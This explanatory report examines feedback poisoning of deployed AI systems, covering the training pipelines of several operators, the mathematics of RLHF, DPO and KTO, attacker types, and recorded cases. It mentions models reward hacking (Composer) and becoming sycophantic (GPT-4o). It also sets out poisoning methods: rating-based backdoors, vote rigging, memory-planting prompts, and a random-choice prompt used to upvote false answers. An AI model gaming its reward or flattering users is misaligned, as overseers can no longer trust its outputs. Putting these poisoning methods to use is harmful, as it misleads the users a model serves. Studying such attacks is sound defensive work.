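# Feedback Poisoning and Reward Model Manipulation in Deployed AI Systems

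## How deployed models learn from feedback

Companies that run chatbots and coding assistants keep changing them after release, based partly on how users react. When a user rates an answer, deletes a suggested line of code or repeats a question in an annoyed tone, the company turns that reaction into training data for a later version of the model. This feedback pipeline consists of collection, storage, filtering, scoring, training, evaluation and release.

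Because the feedback comes from the public, anyone with an account has some chance of influencing the trained model. Feedback poisoning means deliberately supplying or altering feedback so that a model trained on it behaves as the attacker wants. Training can also go wrong without an attacker, either because users' reactions are an imperfect guide to quality or because the model learns to score well without doing the task (reward hacking). How much harm these problems can do depends on how the pipeline uses a single reaction.

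Explicit feedback is a deliberate rating, such as a thumbs-up. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (2026) cites an earlier estimate that only 1–3% of users give such ratings. Operators therefore also use implicit feedback, which they infer from behaviour, such as keeping or deleting a suggested edit. The rules for inferring it can be crude. In RLinf's open-source code-completion example, *A First Look at the “Last Mile” of Agent Deployment*, the editor plugin reports an acceptance when the user presses Tab and a rejection when the user does anything else or lets ten seconds pass, so stopping to answer the phone can be recorded as a rejection.

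### One thumbs-up, from click to release

Meta has published one of the fuller accounts of a feedback pipeline. *CharacterFlywheel* (Nie, Guan et al., 2026) describes how the company trained 15 successive versions of the chat model behind its AI characters on Instagram, WhatsApp and Messenger. Users can give a thumbs-up to a character's reply if they like it.

Meta logs the reaction and the conversation. The service produces millions of interactions, far more than the company can train on, so software filters them. It first removes conversations that fail privacy and safety checks. It then converts each prompt into an embedding, a list of numbers that represents its meaning, and discards prompts whose embeddings are very close to others. Finally, it samples the remaining conversations to meet quotas. For instance, no character may account for more than 3% of the conversations, and at least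 10% must be opening turns. The published quotas include no limit per user.

Trained annotators read some of the conversations and rank alternative replies. Their rankings train a preference model, which supplies the main reward signal. Users' thumbs-up clicks serve as labels for a smaller classifier, which predicts how likely a user is to give a reply a thumbs-up in a given conversation. Nie and colleagues give the classifier a secondary role because user reactions stay noisy even after heavy filtering, whereas Meta can control the quality of its annotators' rankings.

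The classifier scores replies that nobody has rated, so what it learns from the click on one reply also affects how it scores similar replies in other people's conversations.

Meta builds training data for the next version through rejection sampling. Candidate models write several replies to each prompt, a reward model scores them, and Meta keeps the best one if it clears a threshold. Meta tried five user signals for selecting this data and settled on two, the predicted thumbs-up and the predicted chance that the user writes again within ten minutes. The new model first learns to imitate the selected replies (supervised fine-tuning), then trains on preferences and rewards.

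Before release, the candidate goes through benchmarks, automatic checks on style and refusals, and a safety review. Meta also compares its reward scores with the old model's, and treats a win rate above 65% as a warning that the new model has overfitted to the reward model. An A/B test then sends about 10% of traffic to the new model for a week while another 10% stays on the old one. User behaviour matters again at this stage, because engagement helps decide whether the new model ships. If it does, every user gets a model that the one thumbs-up has shifted very slightly.

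### The mathematics of learning from preferences

Meta's preference model is a reward model of the standard kind. For each prompt $x$, which includes the conversation so far, the data contains a chosen response $y_c$ and a rejected response $y_r$. The model gives each response a score $r(x,y)$, and training minimises the Bradley–Terry loss, named after the two statisticians whose 1952 model of paired comparisons it uses:

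$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{RM}} = -\log \sigma\big(r(x,y_c) - r(x,y_r)\big), \qquad \sigma(z) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-z}}$$

The function $\sigma$ converts the difference between the two scores into the probability that a person prefers $y_c$. If the scores are equal, the probability is 0.5 and the loss is 0.69. If the chosen response scores 2 points higher, the probability is 0.88 and the loss is 0.13. Swapping the labels on that second pair raises the loss to 2.13. It also raises the size of the gradient for each score, which equals one minus the probability the model gave to the label, from 0.12 to 0.88. In this example, a false label that contradicts the model's prediction therefore has about seven times as strong an effect on the scores as the true label would.

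Training then adjusts the policy (the model itself, seen as a rule that assigns probabilities to responses) to earn a high score without straying too far from where it started. In reinforcement learning from human feedback, or RLHF, the usual objective is expected reward minus a penalty:

$$\max_{\pi}\;\; \mathbb{E}_{y \sim \pi(\cdot|x)}\big[r(x,y)\big] \;-\; \beta\,\mathrm{KL}\big(\pi(\cdot|x)\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot|x)\big)$$

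Here $\pi$ is the policy in training and $\pi_{\text{ref}}$ is a reference policy, normally a frozen copy from before this stage. The symbol $\mathbb{E}$ denotes an average over the policy's responses. The KL divergence is the average of $\log(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ over those responses. It is zero when the two policies agree and grows as $\pi$ favours responses that the reference would seldom give. The coefficient $\beta$ sets how strongly the objective penalises this divergence.

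This objective has an exact solution:

$$\pi^*(y|x) = \frac{1}{Z(x)}\,\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\,\exp\!\left(\frac{r(x,y)}{\beta}\right)$$

where $Z(x)$ is the constant that makes the probabilities add up to one. To see why, substitute $\pi^*$ into the objective, which becomes $\beta\log Z(x) - \beta\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi^*)$. The first term does not depend on $\pi$, and the second is largest, at zero, when $\pi$ equals $\pi^*$.

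Because of the exponential, a small error in the score can greatly change the odds of a response when $\beta$ is small. If bad feedback raises the score of one kind of response by 0.2, its odds against a response whose score did not change rise by a factor of 1.5 with $\beta = 0.5$, and by a factor of 7.4 with $\beta = 0.1$. The reference policy still limits the damage, because a response that it gives once in a million times remains very rare after either change. That protection weakens if the reference moves too. Nie and colleagues use a KL penalty in Meta's reinforcement learning, but their reference is a moving average of the initial and later checkpoints (saved versions of the model). In the extreme case, where each round uses the previous round's policy as its reference and the same false bonus of 0.2 persists at $\beta = 0.1$, three rounds multiply the odds by about 400. Real training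 stops short of the exact solution, so these figures show the direction of the effect, not its likely size.

Direct preference optimisation (DPO) drops the separate reward model. Rearranging the solution gives the reward in terms of the policy, $r = \beta\log(\pi^*/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \beta\log Z(x)$. Inserting this into the Bradley–Terry loss cancels $Z(x)$, since both responses answer the same prompt, and leaves

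$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{DPO}} = -\log\sigma\!\left(\beta\log\frac{\pi(y_c|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_c|x)} - \beta\log\frac{\pi(y_r|x)}{\pi_{\text{ref}}(y_r|x)}\right)$$

Direct preference optimization (DPO) makes the chosen response more likely and the rejected one less likely, relative to a reference model. A false preference pair changes the policy directly, and the operator has no separate reward model to inspect.

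A lone thumbs-up does not fit this scheme, because it has no rejected partner. As *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) points out, most feedback in practice has that form. Kahneman–Tversky optimisation (KTO), which Ethayarajh and colleagues (2024) introduced in *KTO*, works from single likes and dislikes. Write $h$ for $\log\big(\pi(y|x)/\pi_{\text{ref}}(y|x)\big)$, that is, how much more likely the policy makes a response than the reference does. With the definitions in *Function-Level Execution Feedback for Code Preference Optimization* (2026), the loss for one rated response is

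$$\mathcal{L}_{\text{KTO}} = \begin{cases}\lambda_D\big[1-\sigma(\beta(h - z_0))\big] & \text{if the user liked it}\\[2pt] \lambda_U\big[1-\sigma(\beta(z_0 - h))\big] & \text{if the user disliked it}\end{cases}$$

The baseline $z_0$ is an estimate of the KL divergence between the policy and the reference. A like pushes $h$ above the baseline and a dislike pushes it below. The weights $\lambda_D$ and $\lambda_U$ set how much each kind of rating counts, and *KTO* advises choosing them according to the task and the ratio of likes to dislikes. If an operator sets $\lambda_U$ to twice $\lambda_D$, each dislike counts roughly as much as two likes.

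KTO also differs from DPO in how it responds to labels that contradict what the policy has learned. A label changes the policy most when $h$ is near $z_0$, and less as $h$ moves away from $z_0$ in either direction. Once the policy has firmly learned to avoid a response, a stray "like" for that response changes it very little, whereas a DPO pair that contradicts the policy has nearly its full effect. KTO doesn't offer this protection against bad labels at the start of training, because $h$ is then zero for every response.

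### Four ways a system changes after release

The effect of a rating depends on what the operator updates and how often. The slowest route is periodic retraining. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) reports five major updates to the personality and helpfulness of GPT-4o in ChatGPT within about a year of its launch in May 2024. For each update, OpenAI trained the model again with a mix of reward signals, then ran offline evaluations, hands-on testing by staff and a small A/B test. An April 2025 update added thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings to that mix. OpenAI withdrew it within days because the model had become too eager to please. Meta released updates more often, deploying eight versions of its character model between August 2024 and April 2025. With periodic retraining, a user's input affects nobody until the next version is released. It then affects everyone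 who uses that version until later training overrides it or the company rolls the model back.

Continuous retraining shortens the delay between feedback and a model update to hours. Cursor, a company that makes a code editor, first used it for Tab, the model that suggests a programmer's next edit. *Improving Cursor Tab with online RL* (Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain, 2025) explains the reward with a simplified case in which an accepted suggestion earns 0.75, a rejected one earns −0.25 and showing nothing earns 0. If the chance of acceptance is $p$, showing a suggestion earns an average of $0.75p - 0.25(1-p) = p - 0.25$. A model that maximises this reward will show a suggestion only when it expects at least a one-in-four chance of acceptance. The real reward also depends on the length of the suggestion and on possible jumps to other places in the code.

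Cursor updates its Tab model quickly because its training method, policy gradient, needs reactions to the current model's own suggestions. After every update, Cursor must therefore deploy the new model to users before it can compute the next one. Jackson, Kravtsov and Jain report that this loop takes 1.5 to 2 hours, for a model that handled over 400 million requests a day. The new Tab model made 21% fewer suggestions than its predecessor, with a 28% higher acceptance rate.

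*Improving Composer through real-time RL* (Jackson, Trapani and colleagues, March 2026) describes how Cursor applies the same approach to Composer, its model for longer coding tasks. Each cycle starts with billions of tokens (the word fragments that a model reads and writes) from users' interactions with the current checkpoint. Cursor turns these into rewards, adjusts the model's weights and runs the candidate through its evaluation suites, including its own CursorBench. If the candidate shows no significant regressions, Cursor deploys it. The cycle takes about five hours, so Cursor can release a new checkpoint several times a day.

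In A/B tests of Composer 1.5, the share of the agent's edits that stayed in the codebase rose by 2.28%, dissatisfied follow-up messages fell by 3.13%, and latency fell by 10.3%. Jackson and colleagues give no sample sizes or error margins for these figures, which come from Cursor, the company that sells Composer. They also say that Composer twice learned to exploit flaws in the reward, which Cursor then corrected.

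With Composer, a user's reaction can, within the same day, affect everyone who gets the next checkpoint, and the effect persists because later updates build on the altered weights. Each reaction is one of a great many, though, because the signal is noisy and Cursor has to use large batches. A five-hour cycle leaves little time for the weeks of hands-on testing that a periodic release allows, and an automatic suite catches only the regressions that somebody thought to test for. Not every user contributes, because Cursor may train on prompts and editor actions only if the user has turned Privacy Mode off, according to its *Data Use & Privacy Overview*.

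A more local form of learning leaves the main weights unchanged and trains an adapter, a small set of extra weights, while the system is in use. *CLaaS* (Fallah, Naihin and colleagues, 2026) describes a research prototype that stores conversations and their rewards in a buffer, trains on random batches from it and loads the updated adapter into the running server. In the paper's test, an attacking model tried to persuade Qwen3-8B, a small open model, to break the rules in its system prompt, and an automatic checker supplied the reward. Qwen3-8B followed the rules in 27.2% of cases before training and in 44% to 75% after 100 scenarios, depending on the training algorithm.

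That is a large change from very little data, and it was possible partly because the best-performing setup could keep a conversation in the buffer for up to 50 updates. The test used no false rewards. If users supplied the rewards, a false rating would be reused in the same way. Its effect would reach everyone who shares the adapter, whether one person or all of an operator's customers, and would last until the operator discarded the adapter or later training overwrote it.

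A system with stored memory records what it learned from an episode and looks it up later, without changing its weights. In *Learning on the Job*, Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem (2026) tested their company's memory service, Spark, on 97 simulated banking tasks, with four attempts at each. After every attempt, the agent received feedback and wrote a short rule on what to do in that situation. For the open-weights model Mistral Large, feedback that gave only a verdict of success or failure raised the success rate to 1.6 times that of an agent without memory, and corrections after failures raised it to 2.6 times. Memory built by Mistral Large also helped another model, Claude Sonnet 5, and vice versa.

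Every agent connected to the same memory can use what one user teaches such a system, across sessions, users and models. The lesson is stored as a written rule, whereas a training batch would have averaged it with thousands of other inputs. The rule stays until automatic curation or a person removes it, but removal is straightforward because an operator can read and delete the text. Spark filters out malicious contributions and accepts new rules only after an episode has ended. However, the experiment provides little evidence about false feedback because the benchmark's verdicts were always correct.

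### Other production systems, and what developers leave out

*Echo* (Dong, Liang and colleagues, 2026) describes how Tencent trains the code-completion model in its CodeBuddy product on its users' code. When the model offers a suggestion, the software records the text before and after the cursor, waits until the programmer moves on, and treats the code now between those two passages as the correct answer. A second language model trims this code to a suitable length. Further checks remove invalid code, passwords and malicious patterns, and Tencent gives less weight to edits to which a language model assigns very low probability, such as large pasted blocks. Tencent then trains the completion model to reproduce the remaining code.

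Acceptance of suggestions inside Tencent rose from 25.7% to 35.7% over five months. This was not a randomised test, and the team kept improving the pipeline throughout, but the trained model also did better than its predecessor in a deployment to outside users (37.6% against 25.0%). Edits give an attacker more control than ratings do, because a thumbs-up can only favour something the model already wrote, while an edit supplies the exact text for it to learn. The filters are highly selective, since more than 10,000 daily users sent about 273 requests each and the main training set held just 50,000 examples.

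User reactions can shape a model without serving as its reward, as they do in GitHub Copilot. *Building a Unified Inline Code Editing Model for GitHub Copilot* (2026) describes reinforcement learning in which a language model provides the reward by grading each suggestion as good or bad. Microsoft's engineers then use acceptances and dismissals, both in a benchmark built from recorded reactions and in A/B tests, to help decide which checkpoint to release.

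GitHub's data policy now also allows it to train Copilot's models on a wider range of user reactions, including accepted or modified outputs and thumbs ratings. GitHub announced that from April 24, 2026 it would train on the interactions of Copilot Free, Pro and Pro+ users unless they opt out. Business and Enterprise customers are exempt. Neither the announcement nor GitHub's *Updates to our Privacy Statement and Terms of Service* (2026) specifies whether a rating acts as a reward, selects training examples or has some other use.

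Other developers describe their methods in outline but omit the quantities. OpenAI confirmed that it had begun using thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings as a reward signal, but did not disclose how much weight they carry or how it filters them. Jackson and colleagues do not publish Composer's reward formula. Neither OpenAI nor Composer's developer says whether it limits how much a single account can contribute, which outsiders would need to know before estimating how much influence one determined user could have.

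## What counts as feedback poisoning, and who can do it

Feedback poisoning meets three conditions. The operator uses the feedback to train a model, someone gives or alters that feedback to steer the training, and the effect reaches later conversations and usually other people. The trained model can be any in the feedback pipeline, including a reward model or a classifier like Meta's.

Suppose the promoter of a worthless investment fund coaxes a chatbot into recommending the fund and then clicks thumbs-up. If the operator never trains on ratings, the promoter has only influenced that one conversation. If the operator trains on the click and a later version recommends the fund to strangers slightly more often because of it, the promoter has poisoned the chatbot. If the new version behaves no differently after that training, the promoter has only attempted to poison it. Someone who clicks thumbs-up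 because they sincerely like the recommendation has supplied bad data, but that isn't an attack.

### Attacks that look similar

Large models first train on text from the web, where attackers can plant material. *Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), a taxonomy of attacks from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), explains that some training datasets are only lists of web addresses, so an attacker may be able to buy a few of the listed domains and replace their content. This pre-training poisoning changes a model deliberately and lastingly, but the planted text isn't a reaction to anything a model produced. The owner of a web page can also write anything on it, whereas a person who rates a chatbot's responses doesn't write them.

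A prompt injection places instructions in material that the model reads, such as an email that a user wants summarised. This works because a language model receives instructions and data through the same channel. A jailbreak is a prompt, normally written by the model's own user, that gets round the model's restrictions. Both change what the model writes in that conversation but not its weights. Either can still be a first step towards poisoning. For example, if a user jailbreaks a chatbot and then gives the response a thumbs-up, that response could become a training example.

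Many assistants look up documents when a question arrives and add passages from them to the prompt, a method called retrieval-augmented generation. An attacker who plants a false document in the collection can mislead every user whose question retrieves it. This retrieval poisoning lasts until the operator deletes the document, but nobody trains a model on the document. The effect of a false rating is harder to remove because training builds it into the model's weights.

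Stored memory is harder to classify because a false correction to a memory service like Spark is feedback with a lasting effect, but it leaves the weights unchanged. This is usually called memory poisoning, and the separate name is useful because a stored rule is easier to remove than a trained behaviour.

Honest errors can corrupt feedback without anyone intending to steer the model. For example, if an editor plugin records a user's pause for a phone call as a rejected suggestion, the training data is wrong and the resulting model may be worse. Vassilev and colleagues leave such errors out of their taxonomy, which covers only attacks.

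### Honest campaigns of mass downvotes

The condition about intent should be narrower, because many honest users also want to steer the model. Someone who downvotes a rambling answer, for example, hopes for shorter ones.

Coordinated feedback is not poisoning if each rating is honest. Suppose ten thousand people dislike the cold tone of a chatbot's new version and agree on a forum to downvote every cold reply they get. They mean to change the model, and they may succeed, but each user is truthfully reporting what they think of a reply, which is the information the operator wanted. A definition of poisoning that included this would also include most useful feedback.

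The word is better reserved for feedback that misleads the operator about what raters think of a response, who they are, or how many of them there are. By this test, the campaign becomes poisoning if its members start downvoting good replies to punish the company, or if one member registers fifty accounts, because the operator will then count one opinion fifty times. A firm's staff who upvote every answer that recommends its product are also poisoning the feedback, even if they like the answers, because the operator takes them for people who wanted advice. Voting theory draws a similar line between sincere votes and strategic ones, in which voters misreport their preferences to get a better result.

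Whether a campaign is sincere affects how the operator should respond, though the distinction may be of little use for designing a filter. Operators can't see sincerity in a log. A burst of ten thousand downvotes looks much the same whether the people behind it are annoyed or malicious, and it can spoil the model equally for users who liked the cold tone. But deleting a dishonest campaign cleans the data, while deleting an honest one throws away the complaints the operator set out to collect. If the campaigners are sincere but unrepresentative, giving their ratings less weight is better than discarding them.

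*Attacks against machine learning* (Bursztein, 2018) describes a clear case of insincere feedback. In 2017, users of the message board 4chan set out to lower the CNN app's ranking in Google's and Apple's app stores by leaving thousands of one-star ratings. Elie Bursztein, who worked on Google's defences against abuse, calls this feedback weaponisation and classes it as data poisoning. Under the narrower definition used here, it counts only if the stores trained a model on the ratings, and he doesn't say whether they did.

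### How NIST draws the boundaries

Vassilev and colleagues define poisoning as an attack on a model during training. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data, and in model poisoning, the attacker changes the model or the training process. Feedback poisoning is therefore a kind of data poisoning. Their taxonomy has no separate heading for it, but they name RLHF as a possible target because developers may collect its data from many people.

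NIST's scheme sorts attacks by whether they occur in training or in deployment, which is an awkward fit for chatbots that learn from their users. Among the powers it lists that an attacker might have are "training data control", the ability to insert or modify training examples, and "query access", the ability to send prompts to a finished model and see the output. When a chatbot learns from its users, anyone with query access also has a little training data control, because the prompts and ratings they send to today's model may become training data for the next.

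The taxonomy's categories for labels don't quite fit chatbot users either. In a label-flipping attack, the attacker can change only the labels, while in a clean-label attack, the attacker supplies the examples and someone else labels them. A chatbot user chooses the prompt and the label, but the model writes the response. In *LLM Hypnosis*, Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues (2025) designed a poisoning attack for a user with exactly this control.

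Vassilev and colleagues judge poisoning difficult to carry out in practice because it requires control over training, but they list three real cases: Microsoft's chatbot Tay, Google's spam filter, and the malware classification service VirusTotal. Attackers submitted many near-identical samples of one ransomware family to VirusTotal so that the family would be misclassified. In all three cases, the attackers acted after the system was released and relied on it being updated with new data. An operator that trains on ratings from a feedback button deliberately gives the public the same opportunity, so it cannot rely on the general difficulty of getting into a company's training data for protection.

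### Who can poison feedback

What an attacker can do depends mainly on which parts of a training example they control.

| Attacker | What the attacker controls | What limits the attacker |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary user | The prompt and the rating; in some products, an edited version of the output | The model writes the response, and the operator has many other users |
| Group with many accounts | The same, many times over, and the apparent number of people who agree | Accounts cost money or effort, and similar behaviour may expose the group |
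| Paid rater | The labels on responses that the operator selects | The operator usually chooses the prompts and can give the same item to several raters |
| Data or tool supplier | Whole examples (prompt, response and label), or the software that records and scores feedback | The operator's checks on what it buys |
| Insider | Stored ratings, filters, reward weights or training code | Access controls and review by colleagues |
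| Customer who supplies the reward | The score for every response in that customer's own training run | The trained model normally serves only that customer |

Ordinary users have the weakest position, but they far outnumber insiders and need no special access. Because they don't know the model's weights, its other training data or the operator's filters, security researchers call their attacks black-box attacks. Vassilev and colleagues regard black-box attacks as the most practical kind, because they use only the interfaces that everyone has.

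Extra accounts are easy to buy on the busy black-market forums that Bursztein describes, which sell both accounts and internet addresses. He thinks a major cause of the forums' growth is that companies limit each account or address, which makes additional accounts valuable. A cap on ratings per user therefore makes an attack more expensive but doesn't prevent it.

A paid rater may have much more influence than a user. If 50 raters split a labelling job equally, each supplies 2% of the labels, while a user who sends one of a million ratings supplies 0.0001%. The operator may also trust paid labels more, as Meta does. But the operator knows who its raters are and can check their work against one another's.

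Suppliers and insiders can write the response as well as choose its label, which makes an attack much easier to design. Hillel and colleagues point out that earlier studies of poisoned preference data typically gave the attacker this power. Those results apply to a compromised dataset or a dishonest employee, but don't carry over directly to a member of the public with a thumbs-up button. An insider who edits the reward weights or the training code is manipulating the reward directly, which goes beyond feedback poisoning.

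The customer is an unusual attacker because the operator deliberately gives them control of the reward. Vassilev and colleagues treat public fine-tuning services, which let customers continue training a provider's model, as a form of model control. They warn that customers can use these services to remove a model's refusals. The victim may then be the provider, whose safety rules the model no longer follows, or the people who later use the customer's product.

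### What the attacker wants

An attacker may want to change the model's behaviour on one subject, install a hidden trigger, or make the model worse in general. These aims differ in how much control they require and how likely an operator is to notice them.

A targeted change affects only the inputs the attacker cares about, such as questions about a particular investment fund. The model can behave as before on other inputs, so a general benchmark may miss the change. Vassilev and colleagues call targeted poisoning "notoriously challenging to defend against" and cite an impossibility result for attacks on a whole category of inputs. Ratings suit targeted poisoning well because a user can keep asking about one subject and rate only those answers.

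A backdoor is a trained behaviour that appears only when a trigger, such as a rare phrase, is in the input. Vassilev and colleagues give the example of poisoned human feedback that makes a phrase work as a universal jailbreak, so that the model drops its restrictions whenever the phrase appears. The attacker needs the trigger to be present both in training and when someone uses the model. An attacker who wants a private jailbreak can type the phrase themselves. One who wants to mislead other people needs a trigger those people will type unprompted, such as a company's name, and the backdoor is then hard to tell apart from a targeted change. A paid rater who can't choose the prompts would find it difficult to plant a rare phrase.

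General degradation makes the model worse on everything, and might appeal to a competitor or a vandal. NIST's taxonomy traces it to early research on spam filters. Nelson and colleagues designed spam messages containing long runs of words from legitimate mail. A filter trained on them began to block legitimate mail and became too unreliable to use. Degrading a model just by flipping labels can require changing a large share of the data, and the damage usually shows in standard measures of accuracy. This therefore looks like the least promising of the three aims for a chatbot user, whose ratings are a tiny part of the data and whose damage would have to get past pre-release checks.

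### Recorded cases

Gmail users can report that a message in their spam folder isn't spam, and Google uses these reports to train its spam filter. Bursztein writes that some of the most advanced spammer groups regularly reported huge numbers of spam emails as legitimate to make the filter more likely to let their spam through. Google saw at least four large attempts between late November 2017 and early 2018.

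This is the clearest recorded case of people trying to poison a deployed system through feedback. The attackers filed false reports to change the filter, and if they had succeeded, spam would have reached other people. Bursztein doesn't say that any attempt worked, so the case shows only that people had a motive and tried. Vassilev and colleagues give a different account, in which the attack happened around the time of Tay in 2016 and the attackers sent millions of emails. Bursztein's account deserves more weight because he was describing his employer's system within months of the events.

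Unlike chatbot users, spammers could also control the complete training example, by writing the email and then labeling it.

**Tay.** Microsoft released Tay, a chatbot, on Twitter in March 2016. Within a day it was posting racist and offensive messages, and Microsoft took it offline. Peter Lee, a corporate vice president at Microsoft Research, apologized in *Learning from Tay's introduction* (2016) and blamed "a coordinated attack by a subset of people" who had exploited a vulnerability that Microsoft had overlooked.

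The evidence from 2016 leaves it unclear whether Tay learned offensive phrases from its users, although writers often cite it as the classic case of a chatbot poisoned in this way. Vassilev and colleagues state that Microsoft updated Tay in real time from user interactions, but PCWorld noted that Lee had not explained how the attack worked. Many people believed that users told Tay to repeat offensive phrases and that it then learned them. However, Tay could have repeated phrases on request without learning them. In eWeek's *Microsoft 'Deeply Sorry' for Tay's Twitter Rants*, a Microsoft spokesperson said that users had abused Tay's "commenting skills" to make it respond inappropriately, which would fit this simpler explanation.

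There is also some evidence that Tay learned from users. International Business Times' *Microsoft apologises for teen AI Tay's behaviour* quotes Tay's website as saying "the more you chat with Tay the smarter she gets", so that the experience could be more personalised. That might mean training on everyone's messages or only remembering facts about each user. Microsoft's statements establish that there was a coordinated attack, but not whether it changed what Tay had learned or only what it was posting at the time.

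Visitors to **Chatbot Arena**, a website now called LMArena, type a prompt, read answers from two anonymous models and vote for the better one. The site turns the votes into a ranking with the same Bradley–Terry model that reward models use, except that each AI model gets a single score. A high rank is valuable publicity, so developers have a reason to cheat.

Min, Pang and colleagues (2025), in *Improving Your Model Ranking on Chatbot Arena by Vote Rigging*, simulated an attack on about 1.7 million past votes covering 129 models. The attacker must first identify which models wrote the anonymous answers, for instance with a classifier trained to recognise their styles. An attacker who simply waits for the favoured model to appear and votes for it could need over 10,000 votes to gain a single place. The live site has more than 190 models, so a given model takes part in only about 1% of contests.

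Min and colleagues found a strategy that needs far fewer votes. Because the site calculates all the scores together, a vote between two other models can also raise the favoured model's rank. Most simply, an attacker can lower the score of the model ranked just above the favoured one by voting against it whenever it appears. By choosing the most helpful vote in every contest, the simulated attacker could raise a model's rank with hundreds of votes. In one run, Phi-3-small, a small Microsoft model, gained 15 places, whereas about 27,000 ordinary votes moved it by one.

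*Exploring and Mitigating Adversarial Manipulation of Voting-Based Leaderboards* (2025) reports how many votes an attacker needs to raise a model's rank by voting only in contests that include it. In its simulation, llama-13b, in 129th place with 2,443 votes, needed 126 extra votes to climb one place and 1,246 to climb fifty. These numbers are small in absolute terms, but they equal about 5% and 51% of the model's existing votes. With a detector that identified models with 90% accuracy, the number needed to climb fifty places rose only to 1,383. These counts exclude the many contests in which llama-13b doesn't appear.

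*Leaderboard Hacking* (2026) finds the same ranking method vulnerable to strategic voting, prompts, and choices of which models to enter. It assumes in its main results that the attacker can identify the models, and it leaves tests on live rankings to future work. Min and colleagues also avoided the live site to keep from contaminating its records, and they told its operators about the threat in September 2024.

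Rigged leaderboard votes are dishonest feedback with a lasting effect, but they distort an evaluation rather than train a model. They would become feedback poisoning if a developer trained a model on them, and reward models are trained on this kind of data, pairs of answers with a recorded preference. In an intermediate case, user reactions help decide which version of a model to release, as with Copilot's editing model. False reactions could then influence what users get without entering the training data. The vote counts from the simulations don't apply to either case, because a leaderboard fits one number per model, while a reward model has to score any response to any prompt.

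**AI recommendation poisoning.** In February, Microsoft (2026) reported that companies were trying to plant advertisements in the memory of AI assistants. A website offers a "Summarize with AI" button that opens the visitor's own assistant with a prompt already filled in. The prompt asks for a summary and also tells the assistant to remember the company as a trusted source. If the assistant stores this, it may favour the company in later conversations, and the user may not know why.

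Over 60 days, Microsoft's researchers found 50 distinct prompts of this kind from 31 companies, mostly by examining links in emails. All 31 were real businesses, in fields including health and finance, and one sold security products. Ready-made software for adding the buttons was available for free. These were attempts, and Microsoft says their effect varied between assistants and over time, and that it could no longer reproduce some earlier reports in its own Copilot.

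Despite the name, this is prompt injection that leads to memory poisoning. The companies didn't rate or correct anything, and the model's weights stayed the same. The planted instruction affected only people who clicked, and they can delete it from their saved memories. The report is still useful evidence about motive, because it shows that ordinary businesses with no interest in breaking into anything were willing to bias an AI assistant when doing so took almost no effort. Giving a thumbs-up takes no more effort than adding a button to a web page.

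None of these cases involves an attacker who changed a commercial language model through ratings. NIST's list of real-world poisoning attacks contains no such case, and Hillel and colleagues demonstrated their attack in a laboratory, on two open models with about 7 billion parameters each. The nearest public event is the GPT-4o update that OpenAI trained partly on ratings and then withdrew, but OpenAI attributed the problem to its own oversight.

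This is weak evidence that nobody has tried. A successful attack of this kind would leave behind ordinary-looking ratings and a slight bias on one subject, which outsiders could easily mistake for a quirk of the model. The operator would be best placed to notice, but might prefer to keep quiet. We know about the attempts on Gmail because someone at Google chose to write about them.

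## What an ordinary user can change with ratings alone

Most of what researchers know about poisoning a language model through its feedback button comes from one set of laboratory experiments. Hillel and colleagues, at MIT and IBM, posted the paper in July 2025 and have since revised it. Their attacker has an ordinary account and chooses the prompt and the rating, while the model writes the response. They claim that a single user like this can cause "persistent, system-wide changes to model behavior". Their results support part of that claim. The attack got insecure code into the model's ordinary answers, but false facts mostly showed up only when the model had to choose between ready-made statements.

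*The Dark Side of Human Feedback* (Chen, Guo and colleagues, 2024) describes an earlier attack that used prompts without ratings. The paper assumes that the operator collects users' prompts, has the model answer them during training, and scores the answers with its own reward model. Some of the attacker's prompts drew out toxic responses that the reward model scored highly, and others included a prefix that steered the output. When the attacker supplied 1% of the prompts, the model's toxicity score rose to as much as twice its normal level whenever a trigger word appeared. An attacker who can also rate responses can aim for something more specific than toxicity, such as a particular false claim.

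### Why the prompt has to leave the answer open

A user who wants to upvote a false claim first has to get the model to make it. The user could tell the model to repeat the claim, but it would do so nearly every time, and rewarding a model for something it already does teaches it very little.

Hillel and colleagues get around this with a prompt that asks the model to choose at random between a true answer and a false one. The attacker upvotes the false answer when it comes up and downvotes the true one.

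A short calculation shows why an even chance works best. Suppose the model gives the false answer with probability $p$ and the true one with probability $1-p$. Write $p = \sigma(z)$, so that $z$ is the log-odds of the false answer. Training on an upvote raises $\log p$, and

$$\frac{d \log p}{dz} = 1-p$$

so each upvote pushes $z$ by an amount proportional to $1-p$. The attacker gets to cast that upvote only when the false answer appears, which happens with probability $p$. The average push per prompt is therefore proportional to $p(1-p)$. This is largest, at 0.25, when $p$ is one half. At $p = 0.99$ or $p = 0.01$ it is about 0.01, some 25 times smaller. Downvoting the true answers adds the same amount again, so the best value of $p$ stays the same.

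Good attack prompts differ from others in how uncertain the model is about which response to choose. Hillel and colleagues also say that their prompts work because the starting reward is near zero, where KTO's gradient is large, but that is true of every response at the start of training.

Models favor one answer over the other, but not strongly. Hillel and colleagues report that the false answer came up 43% of the time with OpenAI's GPT-5, 47% with Alibaba's Qwen 2.5-7B and 68% with Zephyr-7B, an open chat model. Even at 68%, the average push is 87% of the maximum, which an even split would give. At GPT-5's rate, an attacker who wanted 200 false answers to upvote would need about 465 prompts, which is tedious but feasible for one person. Hillel and colleagues tested only this first step on GPT-5 and did not train it on the results.

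### Why the effect can reach other people's questions

Other users won't ask the model to pick an answer at random, as the attacker does, so the attack harms them only if what the model learns from those prompts carries over to ordinary questions.

It can carry over because the same weights produce every response. Let $x_p$ be the attacker's prompt, $x_t$ a stranger's question and $y$ the false answer. After one small training step of size $\eta$ that makes $y$ more likely in response to $x_p$, the change for the stranger is roughly

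$$\Delta \log \pi(y|x_t) \;\approx\; \eta\,\big\langle \nabla \log \pi(y|x_p),\; \nabla \log \pi(y|x_t)\big\rangle$$

Each gradient $\nabla$ is the direction to move the weights to make $y$ more likely for that prompt. The angle brackets denote an inner product, which is positive when the two directions broadly agree and zero when they are perpendicular. To increase this agreement, the stronger version of the attack appends the stranger's likely question to the random-choice prompt, so that training rewards the false answer in a context that contains that question.

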